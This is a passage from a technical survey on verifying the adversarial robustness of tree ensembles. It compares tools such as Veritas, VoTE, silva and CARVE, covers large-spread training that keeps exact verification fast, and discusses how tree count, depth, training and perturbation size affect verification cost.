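In the last row, the exact integer program needed only 0.66 seconds per input for an ensemble of 1,000 trees, less than Veritas took to find a bound. In the 2019 tests it took 23 seconds on a model of the same size. Devos, Meert and Davis note that the integer program runs faster with a newer solver than earlier papers reported, but they could not explain why it was so fast on this model. It is therefore worth trying an exact solver before settling for a bound, even on a large ensemble.

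Stopping the exact solver early is much less useful, because the integer program's upper and lower bounds stay far apart until the solver has nearly finished. In these experiments, stopping each run once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved 12 minutes of the solver's 114 hours. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and its answer was within 20% of the exact radius in 82% of cases.

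### When a tighter bound makes no difference

A better bound on the margin does not always increase the certified radius. The first version of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, from October 2020, describes a test on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. Veritas had a better margin bound than merging in all 12,600 calculations, but this led to a larger certified radius in only 15.5% of cases. In the rest, both bounds led to the same decisions in the binary search. Veritas could prove that its radius was optimal in 99% of cases, partly because pixel values are whole numbers, so it only has to locate r* to the nearest grey level.

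The same version includes harder tests, in which the program looks for an ensemble's highest output over a randomly chosen region instead of a small ball. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each run had 30 seconds. On three of the four datasets, the gap between Veritas's bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. On the fourth, a version of HIGGS, the figure was 69%. Merging achieved gaps this small in only 3% to 11% of cases on the first three datasets. Bounds this close give a useful estimate of the highest output, but they can easily be too far apart to show whether a margin is positive.

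Veritas also accepts extra constraints, as long as a forbidden combination of leaves stays forbidden when more leaves are added. Devos, Meert and Davis used such constraints to find the shots from outside the penalty area that a football model rated most likely to score. Some of these shots were next to the corner flags. The training data had only 11 shots from there, 8 of them goals, probably because the labellers had recorded most kicks from the corner as passes or crosses.

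### Several classes at once

Comparing two classes at a time is enough to prove ordinary robustness, but not to determine whether a targeted attack can succeed, where the attacker wants one particular class to win. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) give an example of a three-class random forest in which class 0 can beat each of the other classes separately, but no input makes it beat both. For one input, the scores for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 beats only class 1. For another, they are 16, 20 and 8, so it beats only class 2.

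Their version of Veritas tracks all the classes in a single search. For each partial combination, it takes the highest total that the target class could still reach and the lowest total that each rival could still reach. The score is the target's total minus the largest rival total.

They tested about 136,000 targeted questions on seven datasets. On the six real datasets, pairwise comparison was inconclusive for 7% to 30% of the questions. In these cases, the target class could outscore each rival somewhere in the ball, but no input was found where it outscored all of them at once. This problem affects only targeted questions, although the paper presents these cases as incorrect results in robustness checking. Pairwise certificates against any change of class remain valid.

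The largest boosted model had 20 trees for each of 26 letters, or 520 trees of depth 5, and took an average of 0.15 seconds per question. The ten-digit model had only 100 trees but averaged 0.84 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 7 seconds. Pairwise comparison took less than 0.01 seconds on that model because each search involved only two classes. Devos, Cascioli and Davis chose model sizes to avoid timeouts, so these figures don't show how large a model the method can handle.

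### Many inputs and new questions

Cascioli and colleagues speed up repeated queries by first searching only the features that attacks usually change. They applied this shortcut to both Veritas and the integer program. For 10,000 inputs and boosted trees, the full Veritas search took between 6.4 seconds and 12 minutes, depending on the dataset, while the integer program took up to 3.7 hours. The comparison favours Veritas because it only checked whether an adversarial example existed within a fixed distance ε, whereas the integer program looked for the closest one.

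Veritas was another 1.4 to 3.8 times faster when it used the shortcut and ran a full search only if the short one failed. Leaving out the full search made it up to 20 times faster, but the method is then only an attack, because a failed short search doesn't prove that the input is robust. Across all experiments and both search methods, the short search missed an existing adversarial example for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% at most.

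*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses bounds that improve over time to measure the extent of fairness or robustness violations, instead of only checking whether one exists. Its method, BoxQTE, computes upper and lower bounds on that extent from the division of the input space into boxes, and it can run on several processors at once.

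## Are random forests harder to verify than boosted trees, and what else drives the cost?

Neither random forests nor boosted trees are always harder to verify. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, a random forest took over an hour to verify and boosted trees of the same size took a second. On signals from electric drives, boosted trees took 23 times as long as a forest. Changing either the verifier or the training settings can reverse which kind takes longer, and few published comparisons hold them fixed.

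### The same sum from trees of different shapes

A verifier can treat both kinds of ensemble as a sum of trees, but the trees usually differ in shape. Boosted trees typically have a depth of 2 to 10 (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*), and boosting captures complicated patterns by adding more trees. Forest trees are usually deeper and have more leaves.

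An ensemble of K full trees of depth d allows 2^(dK) leaf combinations, so 100 trees of depth 5 and 25 trees of depth 20 both allow 2⁵⁰⁰. Counting combinations therefore doesn't settle whether random forests or boosted trees are harder to verify.

Averaging does make it easier to verify that predicted probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, a property Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked for both kinds of model. Every leaf of a random forest already holds probabilities, so bounding each tree separately proves the property in a fraction of a second. Boosted trees convert the sum of their trees' outputs into probabilities only at the end. For them, the same bounds were too loose, and the exact check took up to 2.4 hours on a problem with only six features.

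### VoTE lists the regions with constant output

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), divides the inputs being verified into boxes on which the ensemble's output is constant, and checks each box. It goes through the trees in order, splitting the current box along the edges of each tree's leaf boxes and discarding the empty pieces. For each remaining piece, it adds the leaf's value to a running total and moves on to the next tree.

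In the three-stump example at ε = 0.2, stump A cuts the ball at x1 = 0.6, stump B cuts the lower piece at 0.4, and stump C cuts nothing. This leaves the same three regions as before.

In the first case study, a model with six input features predicts whether two simulated vehicles on curved paths will collide. For a forest of 25 trees with depth up to 20, VoTE checked 3,000 test inputs at ε = 0.05 in 42 minutes, or under a second each on average.

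The digits were much harder. VoTE could list every region of the input space for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. VoTE saves work only when leaves from different trees conflict, which is rare here because, with 784 pixels available, different trees seldom test the same one. To make robustness checks feasible, the researchers let an attacker change only one 5 × 5 block of pixels at a time.

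### A bound before each cut

Listing every region is wasteful when a whole group of them gives the right class. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, also from 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE compute a range for the output before each cut, by separately adding up the lowest values and the highest values of the remaining trees. If the whole range gives the right class, the box is finished. If it gives a wrong class, the input is not robust, and VoTE cuts the box again only if the range leaves the class undecided.

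This applies the tree-by-tree bound to smaller and smaller boxes. On the three stumps, VoTE can stop after the cut at 0.6 because the bounds are then positive on both sides, as they were when Devos and colleagues' SMT method made the same cut. The saving depends on the order of the trees. VoTE follows the order in the model file, and starting with C would have saved nothing.

On the vehicle problem, the time for a forest of 25 trees of depth 15 fell from 27 minutes to 2 seconds. VoTE could now handle digit images in which every pixel could change by less than one grey level. The whole test set took 12 seconds with 25 trees of depth 10 and 2.1 hours with 50 trees, but VoTE could not handle 75 trees.

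### Abstract interpretation with boxes

Abstract interpretation, a method from software checking, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. It uses a simple shape that contains the set and tracks every result the program could give. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies the method to trees with a tool called silva.

Silva starts with a box around the input and finds the leaves that the box can reach in each tree. Adding up their scores gives a range for each class. Silva rules out a class if its highest score is below another class's lowest. With ranges of 4–6, 0–2, 5–7 and 1–4 for four classes, only the first and third remain possible. If only the original class remains, the box is safe. If the original class has been ruled out, every point in the box is an adversarial example. Otherwise, silva cuts the box along the leaves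 of the next tree.

Boxes make this exact because a test on one feature splits a box into two smaller boxes with no loss of precision. Trees that test a combination of features, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 3, would need another shape, and Ranzato and Zanella designed the method so that a user can swap the shape. Silva first examines the box most likely to contain a failure, which helps on vulnerable inputs, but on robust inputs it still has to rule out a failure in every box.

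For a forest of 50 trees of depth 10, silva took 0.44 seconds per digit image on average and 42 seconds on the hardest one.

How a forest combines its trees can also affect verification time. With 50 trees of depth 5, checking all 10,000 digit images took 67 seconds when each tree cast a vote and 812 seconds when the forest averaged probabilities. At depth 25 the difference nearly disappeared. Most leaves in deep trees probably contain a single class, in which case averaging gives the same result as voting.

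### The same models, with memory measured

Ranzato and Zanella found silva faster than VoTE, but they had trained separate models for the two tools. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) repeats their finding. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) ran both tools on silva's models, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. They converted each file to VoTE's format and back to check that nothing had changed.

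| Model | silva: time | VoTE: time | silva: memory | VoTE: memory | Unsolved images (silva / VoTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4.5 GB | 96 MB | 0 / 0 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51 GB | 127 MB | 33 / 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51 GB | 68 MB | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9.6 GB | 155 MB | 0 / 0 |
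| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 35 GB | 231 MB | 73 / 68 |

VoTE was never slower than Silva, and on the third model Silva used 755 times as much memory. VoTE follows one combination of leaves to the end before starting another, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees. Silva holds many unfinished boxes at once, which probably explains the difference in memory.

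The 2021 paper also formally describes the 2019 method as abstract interpretation and adds a way to run it in parallel, which is practical because the method uses little memory. With 32 cores, verifying the third model took 296 seconds instead of 7,860, although 11 more images timed out.

The paper's second case study was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Other researchers had compressed its huge table of advice into 45 neural networks. The system has ten requirements, one of which limits the allowed advice when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled two million inputs for each network, replaced any for which the network's answer violated a requirement, and trained boosted ensembles of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the samples.

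Six requirements held on every model they applied to. The other four failed on at least one model, even though no training example violated them. Most checks took about a second per model and the slowest took about ten minutes, with roughly 210 MB of memory. These ensembles are larger than any of the digit models above, and the requirements cover large regions instead of small balls. VoTE could handle them, probably because the system has few inputs, so the trees test the same ones repeatedly.

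### Forests against boosted trees

The table compares total times for forests and boosted trees with the same number of trees and the same depth limit.

| Data | Verifier | Trees, depth | Forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | VoTE, listing regions | 25, 15 | 1,637 s | 576 s |
| Vehicles | VoTE with bounds | 25, 15 | 2 s | 5 s |
| Digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's models | VoTE with bounds | 50, 10 | 7,636 s | 23,292 s |
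| Digits, Ranzato and Zanella's models | VoTE with bounds | 50, 10 | 7,704 s | 5 s |
| Digits, Ranzato and Zanella's models | silva | 50, 10 | 4,353 s | 1 s |
| Electric drives | silva | 25, 5 | 6 s | 142 s |

The first two rows appear to use the same models and differ only in the verifier, since their accuracy and robustness match. Listing regions was slower for the forest because it has more regions, but the bounds helped the forest more.

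The third and fourth rows are more surprising because the tool, perturbation and size are the same, yet the boosted trees took 23,292 seconds in one and 5 in the other. A difference between the computers can't explain this, since the two forests took almost the same time. The boosted models had nearly equal accuracy, but one was robust on 16% of the images and the other on 92%. Ranzato and Zanella used the default learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the sum. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their earlier paper and probably did so here. The difference in learning rate could be the cause, but nobody has tested this.

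Models of the same size can also differ in accuracy. On the electric drives, the boosted trees in the last row had 98.1% accuracy and the forest had 89.5%. But the forest was still faster to verify when accuracy was roughly matched. A forest of 20 trees of depth 10 reached 99.6% accuracy and took 20 seconds, while 30 boosted trees of depth 7 reached 99.1% and took almost seven hours.

The 2025 study by Gerlach and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained eight kinds of model on six datasets and verified them with the integer program at a fixed ε. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and the dataset accounted for most of that range, but on any one dataset the slowest model still took about a hundred times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were generally the quickest to verify, and most forests took about ten times as long.

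The tuning process chose a different depth and number of trees for each method, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ensemble type. Gerlach and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size. They believe the way each method chooses its splits also matters, but they did not test this with models of equal size. One of their boosted methods produces stumps, which Andriushchenko and Hein's sorting algorithm verifies in milliseconds, so the solver's time on those models overstates how long verification needs to take.

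None of these studies compared forests and boosted trees with the same number of leaves and the same accuracy. For a particular model, the only safe way to find out how long verification takes is to time a verifier on a sample of inputs.

### Number of trees and depth

Ranzato and Zanella's results allow a fairly clean comparison of size because one number changes while the data, perturbation, tool and training settings stay the same.

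| Models | Change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, forests of depth 5 | 25 to 50 trees | 7 s | 812 s |
| Digits, forests of 25 trees | depth 5 to 25 | 7 s | 29 s |
| Electric drives, forests of depth 10 | 20 to 35 trees | 20 s | 833 s |
| Electric drives, forests of 30 trees | depth 5 to 20 | 20 s | 532 s |
| Electric drives, boosted trees of depth 5 | 20 to 30 trees | 36 s | 1,031 s |
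| Electric drives, 25 boosted trees | depth 5 to 7 | 142 s | 8,203 s |

Adding trees always increased verification time substantially. Depth affected the time less for the forests than for the boosted trees, where two extra levels multiplied it by 58. The boosting library, CatBoost, uses the same test across a whole level of a tree, so every extra level doubles the number of leaves. A branch of a forest tree stops growing once all its training examples have the same class, so raising the depth limit may add few leaves. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that some inputs took so long to verify for the boosted trees because more leaves were reachable. Results for CatBoost may therefore not apply to libraries that grow less regular trees.

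Gerlach and colleagues reported exponential growth in time on a grid of ordinary forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. Time rose steeply with both the number of trees and their depth, but it may have grown as a large power instead of exponentially. The times cover the whole search for a suitable ε, which they repeated for every forest. Since ε mostly shrank as the trees got deeper, and a smaller ball reaches fewer leaves, depth could increase the time even more at a fixed ε.

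*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* reports that, for boosted trees, the gap between Veritas's upper and lower bounds widened with both tree depth and the number of trees. Similarly, VeriGB often timed out only when ensembles had many trees and those trees were deep.

### How many features can change

The running-time bound of Chen, Zhang and colleagues depends heavily on the number of features until that number is large, after which it has no effect. VoTE's results fit this, since verifying 25 trees was practical with six features but five trees were too many with 784. But the two VoTE problems also differ in other ways, and traffic-sign models were easier for VeriGB to verify than digit models, despite having four times as many features.

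The digit experiments with bounds provide a better test, because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked the same models against two kinds of attacker. For 50 boosted trees of depth 10, the check took 105 seconds when only a 5 × 5 block could change at a time, and 23,292 seconds when all the pixels could. A forest of the same size took 88 and 7,636 seconds. With 25 trees, the forest check was faster when every pixel could change, taking 12 seconds instead of the 55 needed for blocks, because the block check has to be repeated for hundreds of positions on each image. The number of features an attacker can change therefore matters mainly when there are many trees to combine.

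### The size of the ball

A larger ε lets the ball reach more leaves. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* uses this to set the difficulty of random test problems, from easy ones where 10% of the leaves are reachable to hard ones where nearly all are. It also criticizes the digit tests of VoTE and silva for testing only changes of one grey level, the easiest case. Their run times are a poor guide to how long verification takes for larger perturbations.

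Verification time need not keep rising with ε, though, because a large enough ball contains many adversarial examples and a search can stop at the first one it finds. In the most direct test of ε's effect so far, VeriGB's timeouts barely changed between one and five grey levels on the same models, but this test covers only one tool and one range.

### Training, and a few very slow inputs

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained their vehicle models after adding 25 noisy copies of every training example, keeping the number of trees and the depth limit the same. The original VoTE's verification time rose from 42 minutes to 14.8 hours on the largest forest, but only from about 8.5 to 27 minutes on the largest boosted model. They found that many branches in the forests trained without noise had stopped short of the depth limit, so the noisy data had produced bigger trees. Forests with the same depth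 limit can therefore differ greatly in size, and a paper that reports only the limit omits the tree size, which affects verification time.

Other kinds of robust training have no consistent effect on verification time. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests, forests trained with two robust splitting rules took about as long to verify as ordinary forests. The forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, so verification takes up most of the time needed to tune them. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the integer program was faster on the robust boosted model than on the ordinary one for five datasets and slower for four, but some of the robust models also had deeper trees. Integer programming could also solve one robust digit model but not another of the same size, which again suggests that training affects verification difficulty in ways other than by changing model size.

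Verification time also varies widely between inputs to the same model. For 25 boosted trees of depth 7 on the electric drives data, silva averaged 0.82 seconds per input, but the slowest tenth averaged 8.1 seconds and accounted for nearly all the time. One input took 23 minutes. In a test by Calzavara and colleagues, silva left 434 inputs of a conventional ensemble undecided after one second each, and 190 were still undecided after a minute. Some of the integer-programming results are averages over 50 inputs, which can easily miss such slow inputs or give one of them too much weight.

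## Can an ensemble be trained so that exact verification stays fast?

Exact verification can stay fast if training ensures that a permitted change to any one feature affects at most one tree. Calzavara and colleagues do this by keeping the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature far enough apart, and they call the result a large-spread ensemble. Unlike stumps, its trees can have any depth, and exact verification under l∞ takes a single pass through them. The restriction can reduce accuracy, and a larger ε requires wider gaps between thresholds.

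### Thresholds more than 2ε apart

The spread ψ of an ensemble is the smallest distance between two thresholds that test the same feature in different trees. The ensemble is large-spread for a ball of radius ε if

ψ > 2ε.

Thresholds inside one tree can be as close together as they like.

Within the ball, each feature ranges over an interval of width at most 2ε. Two thresholds more than 2ε apart can't both lie in that interval, so any thresholds it does contain belong to a single tree. Every other tree takes the same branch at its tests of that feature, wherever in the interval the value falls. An attacker can therefore treat the trees one at a time:

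1. For each tree, find the worst leaf the ball reaches. Getting there requires moving only features whose intervals contain one of that tree's thresholds.
2. Those moves don't change the path through any other tree.
3. Make the moves for all the trees at once. The resulting input reaches the worst leaf of every tree.

Under l∞, the combined change is only as large as the largest single change, so this input is still inside the ball. The tree-by-tree bound therefore equals the exact worst margin for every input.

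The three-stump example violates the large-spread condition. Stumps A and B test x1 at 0.6 and 0.4, so the spread is 0.2, but a ball with ε = 0.2 is 0.4 wide. That is why the bound was −1.5 instead of 0.5. For any ε below 0.1, the same ensemble is large-spread and the bound is exact.

Either of two changes makes the bound exact in the example at ε = 0.2. The first moves B's threshold down to 0.1, so the ball no longer reaches B's −1 leaf, and the bound and the worst margin are both 0.5. The second keeps B's threshold at 0.4 but has B test a new feature x3, which also has the value 0.5. The attacker can then raise x1 and lower x3 together, so the worst margin equals the bound of −1.5 and the input is no longer robust. A large spread makes robustness easy to determine but does not guarantee it. It also rules out the robustness that arises when attacks on different trees require opposite changes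 to the same feature.

The condition is the same under l1, l2 and l∞, because the distance between two thresholds is the difference between two numbers. It is much stricter under l0, where no two trees may share a feature, because a changed feature can take any value and cross every threshold.

### Counting votes under any norm

For a forest that takes a majority vote, Calzavara and colleagues give an exact algorithm that works for all these norms. With m trees, where m is odd, the attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes. For each tree, the algorithm records the distance from the input to the nearest leaf with the wrong label, which is zero if the tree is already wrong. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a leaf within the attacker's reach, the input is robust. Otherwise, the algorithm sorts the distances and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest.

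The attacks on different trees move different features, so their combined distance is the largest of the individual distances under l∞, their sum under l0 and l1, and the square root of the sum of their squares under l2. An attack exists exactly when this distance is at most ε.

Suppose a forest has five trees, ε is 0.3, and the distances for four of the trees are 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3, while the attacker cannot change the fifth tree's vote. Suppose also that the attack on each tree moves a single feature, so that each distance is the same in l1, l2 and l∞. The attacker needs three trees, and the closest three together require a perturbation of 0.25 in l∞, about 0.27 in l2 and 0.35 in l1. Only the l1 perturbation exceeds ε, so the input is robust only under l1.

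This takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes. Attacking the trees with the smallest distances is always optimal because every vote counts the same. The proof also rules out a smaller perturbation that attacks several trees jointly, by showing that any successful attack on a large-spread forest splits into separate attacks on individual trees, none of which can be smaller than the distance the algorithm recorded for that tree.

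### Pushing thresholds apart

Ordinary forests don't meet the large-spread condition. On the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues used, every pair of trees from a scikit-learn forest violated it, apparently because the trees reuse a few important features with the same thresholds. Picking compatible trees out of a larger forest therefore doesn't work in practice, and deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

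Their training program, LSE, combines selection with changes to the thresholds:

1. It trains an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as the user wants, and starts from one tree chosen at random.
2. It picks the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features.
3. Wherever two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller and raises the larger by a random amount, between half of ε and one and a half times ε. This can create new conflicts, so it repeats the step for up to 100 or 500 rounds.
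4. If no conflicts remain, it keeps the tree. Otherwise it discards the tree and tries another.

The program does not relabel the leaves after moving a threshold, and Calzavara and colleagues warn that too many rounds can reduce the model's accuracy. It can also fail by running out of trees. For larger forests, the researchers therefore sometimes divide the features into groups, train a small large-spread forest on each group, and merge the results. Trees from different groups share no features, so the merged forest is also large-spread, but each tree learns from only part of the data. The best 101-tree forests for web spam used five or six groups, while most of the other models did best without division.

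### What the forests gained and lost

The table compares standard and large-spread forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest ε tested. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the forest classifies correctly throughout the l∞ ball. Some figures for standard forests are ranges because the verifier, silva, ran for at most one second per input.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: standard | Robust: large-spread |
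|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The digit forest lost no accuracy and became far more robust. The web spam forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of robustness, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who doesn't need the proofs. Calzavara and colleagues say that the accuracy is still well above what always guessing the larger class would give, which is 70% for web spam, and that making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy. Smaller forests, with 25 trees of depth 4, lost at most two points of accuracy and were at least as robust as standard ones in every test.

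On the malware data, they traced the loss to the features the forests used. The standard forest relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forest made more use of categorical ones, which are harder to attack with small changes.

CARVE, a verifier for large-spread forests, checked the whole digit test set in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB of memory. On the standard forest, silva took four hours with limits of one minute and 64 GB per image. A limit of ten minutes per image still left 166 images undecided.

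Each tool ran on a different forest, so the comparison measures the new training method and the new verifier together. Much of the gain may come from training. Silva begins by adding up each tree's range of outputs, and for a large-spread forest under l∞, that first step proves the robustness of every robust input. Silva might therefore be nearly as fast as CARVE on the same forest, but the experiments don't test this.

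Training was quick for moderate-sized ensembles, taking at most 145 seconds for 75 trees. With 101 trees and the largest ε, it took 137 seconds on the digits and about half an hour on web spam. Some important features of the spam data have mostly near-zero values, so the original thresholds lie close together and are hard to separate.

### Boosted trees: exact under l∞ again

Boosted trees don't have equal votes, so an attacker may have to choose between a small change to the input that barely moves the score and a larger one that moves it a lot. In a later paper (final version 2025), Calzavara and colleagues describe this choice by giving each reachable leaf an "adversarial gain", which is the amount the margin falls if the input lands there instead of in its original leaf. The attacker picks at most one new leaf per tree and tries to maximise the total gain while keeping the combined change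 inside the ball.

Under l∞, a single perturbation within the ball can reach any selection of reachable leaves, one per tree. The best attack therefore takes the leaf with the largest gain in every tree, and subtracting the total gain from the original margin gives the exact worst margin. This calculation is equivalent to the tree-by-tree bound and takes O(N) time.

Under l1 and l2, the attacker's moves share one budget, so choosing among them is a knapsack problem, as with stumps. Keeping thresholds apart can't remove this difficulty, because each stump in Wang and colleagues' hardness proof uses a different feature, so the ensemble is already large-spread. Calzavara and colleagues give a similar proof, based on the problem of deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target.

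They offer a dynamic program instead. Let M(i, q) be the largest total gain available from the first i trees with a budget of q. Each reachable leaf of tree i has a cost w and a gain g, and

M(i, q) = max{ M(i−1, q), M(i−1, q − w) + g },

where the maximum covers every leaf with w ≤ q. The first term leaves tree i alone. For l0, the cost is the number of features changed. For l1 and l2, it is the distance or its square, multiplied by a power of ten large enough to make it a whole number. Every extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider, so the program is fast only when the data need few decimals. A user can also round the costs down and the budget up, which keeps the verifier sound but no longer complete.

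The paper includes l0 among the NP-hard cases, but this seems to be a mistake. An attacker can't usefully change more features than the ensemble tests, so the table never needs to be wider than the number of tested features, and the paper's own algorithm runs in polynomial time for l0. The hardness proof for l0 represents a number s by s separate features, which can make the ensemble exponentially larger than the problem it encodes.

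### Blocking thresholds during boosting

Training is simpler for boosted trees than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a popular boosting library, to record every threshold it uses. Later trees can't split the same feature at a threshold that would violate the condition. The trees need no repairs, and each new tree can correct errors that the restriction caused in earlier ones. If the permitted splits run out, training stops early.

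The next table compares the most accurate standard and large-spread models they found. The verifiers for the standard models had ten seconds per input.

| Dataset | Ball | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: standard | Robust: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | l∞, 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | l∞, 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
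| Web spam | l∞, 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| T-shirts and dresses | l1, 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | l0, 3 pixels | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Web spam | l0, 3 features | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |

Under l∞, the restriction did not reduce accuracy at this precision. Its effect on robustness is clear only for the digits, because the ranges for the other two standard models are wide enough to include the large-spread figures. The "unknown" entry marks a model for which the integer program timed out on more than 90% of the inputs.

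Under l1, the large-spread clothing model was less robust than the standard one. Calzavara and colleagues say this happens when the best large-spread model is much smaller than the standard one, and that their main aim is fast verification, not robustness. They add that a user could avoid such cases by choosing model settings for robustness as well as accuracy, which is practical when each candidate takes seconds to verify. They did not do this, to keep the comparison fair.

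Boosting also removed most of the accuracy loss seen in the forests. With 101 trees and ε = 0.0006, the large-spread boosted model for web spam had 97% accuracy and was robust on 96% of inputs, compared with 85% and 82% for the large-spread forest. The forest's loss therefore came largely from how it was built rather than from the spread condition alone.

For a fairer test of speed, the researchers trained standard boosted models of the same size as the large-spread ones and verified 500 inputs on each. At the largest l∞ balls, silva took 3,448 seconds on the standard clothing model and 2,142 on the web spam one, while the new verifier, CARVE-GBM, took 4 seconds on each large-spread model. For l0 on web spam, the integer program took 902 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 2. Silva was faster only on the digits, where at ε = 0.01 it took 1 second and CARVE-GBM took 13. The researchers have no clear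 explanation for why silva verified that model so quickly. A polynomial-time guarantee is most useful on models where a general solver is slow, and it is hard to predict which those will be.

### The price of keeping trees apart

The user has to choose ε before training but can still verify smaller values later, because an ensemble with spread ψ allows fast exact verification under l∞ for every ε below ψ/2. For larger ε, the tree-by-tree bound is still sound but may be loose, and an exact answer requires a general solver or a new model. Likewise, the fast method can find the minimal adversarial perturbation r* exactly only if r* is below ψ/2.

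A larger ε also allows fewer trees. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and its thresholds in different trees must be more than 2ε apart, fewer than 1 + 1/(2ε) trees can use it. The limit is 34 trees per feature at ε = 0.015, ten at ε = 0.05 and only two at ε = 0.3, the radius Andriushchenko and Hein used for the digits 2 and 6. With 784 pixels, there may still be enough features for all the trees. With six features and ε = 0.05, an ensemble in which every tree needs all six could have at most ten trees, and fewer if the useful thresholds lie close together.

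The main experiments avoid this problem, since every dataset had at least 254 features and the l∞ balls were small. But having few features is not always an obstacle, even with a large ball. Calzavara and colleagues also tested two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 features, where the large-spread models lost at most two points of accuracy. For two of the three properties they checked, the thresholds had to be far apart only on features that a spammer can change cheaply, or on just one of those features. Limiting the requirement in this way is a sensible way to save room when the attacker's abilities are known. The third property covered all the features. On the dataset of spam web addresses, it required thresholds more than three standard deviations apart, yet the model matched the standard one's accuracy of 99%.

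All three properties held for every test input, and each check of a whole test set took at most 12 seconds. However, the properties limit how far the score can move but don't require the class to stay the same. For the web addresses, the third property allows the log-odds of spam to change by 15, which is enough to take a probability from 0.06% to 99.94%. The results are therefore good evidence that verification is fast, but they provide little evidence about whether a spammer could evade the model.

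Andriushchenko and Hein instead train on the tree-by-tree bound, without restricting the thresholds. On the digits 2 and 6, this made the bound nearly exact for a ball ten times wider than the largest l∞ ball in the table above. Unlike a large spread, this training doesn't guarantee that the bound is exact for any particular input. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that combining their restriction with robust training could make the models harder to attack, but they have not tested this.

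The conference reviewers' main concern was that all the experiments had only two classes. Calzavara and colleagues note that standard techniques turn a problem with more classes into several two-class problems. This may use up thresholds quickly, because comparing two classes' scores exactly requires a large spread across the trees of both classes, and comparing every pair requires it across the whole ensemble. The trees for ten digits would all have to share one limited supply of thresholds.

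## What does a guarantee over all inputs cost?

Most of the methods so far verify one input at a time. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's age alone can ever decide a loan needs an answer that covers every possible applicant. This takes much longer to compute, and current tools usually check one feature at a time.

### What a known input saves

When a solver searches only a small ball around one input, it can rule out most leaves before the search begins, about 80% of them in the digit model that Devos and colleagues tested. When it searches the whole input space, it has to keep every leaf. Many global questions, such as Kumar's rule about stronger shaking, also compare two unknown inputs and therefore need two copies of the ensemble.

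The simplest global guarantee would be that any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same class. No useful classifier with continuous features can satisfy it, because a model that predicts both classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university with a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost equal grades can get different answers without anything being wrong. A guarantee over all inputs therefore has to rule out a narrower kind of failure.

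### Can one feature flip the prediction?

An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features, by any amount, can change the predicted class of some input. In the three-stump example, no change to x1 alone flips the prediction for the input (0.5, 0.5). But the ensemble is sensitive to x1, because when x2 is 0.9, raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the output from 1.5 to −0.5.

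Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, also require the model to be confident. One input must have a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p, and the other at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, one output must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62. The stumps are not sensitive to x1 at that level because no input has an output below −0.5.

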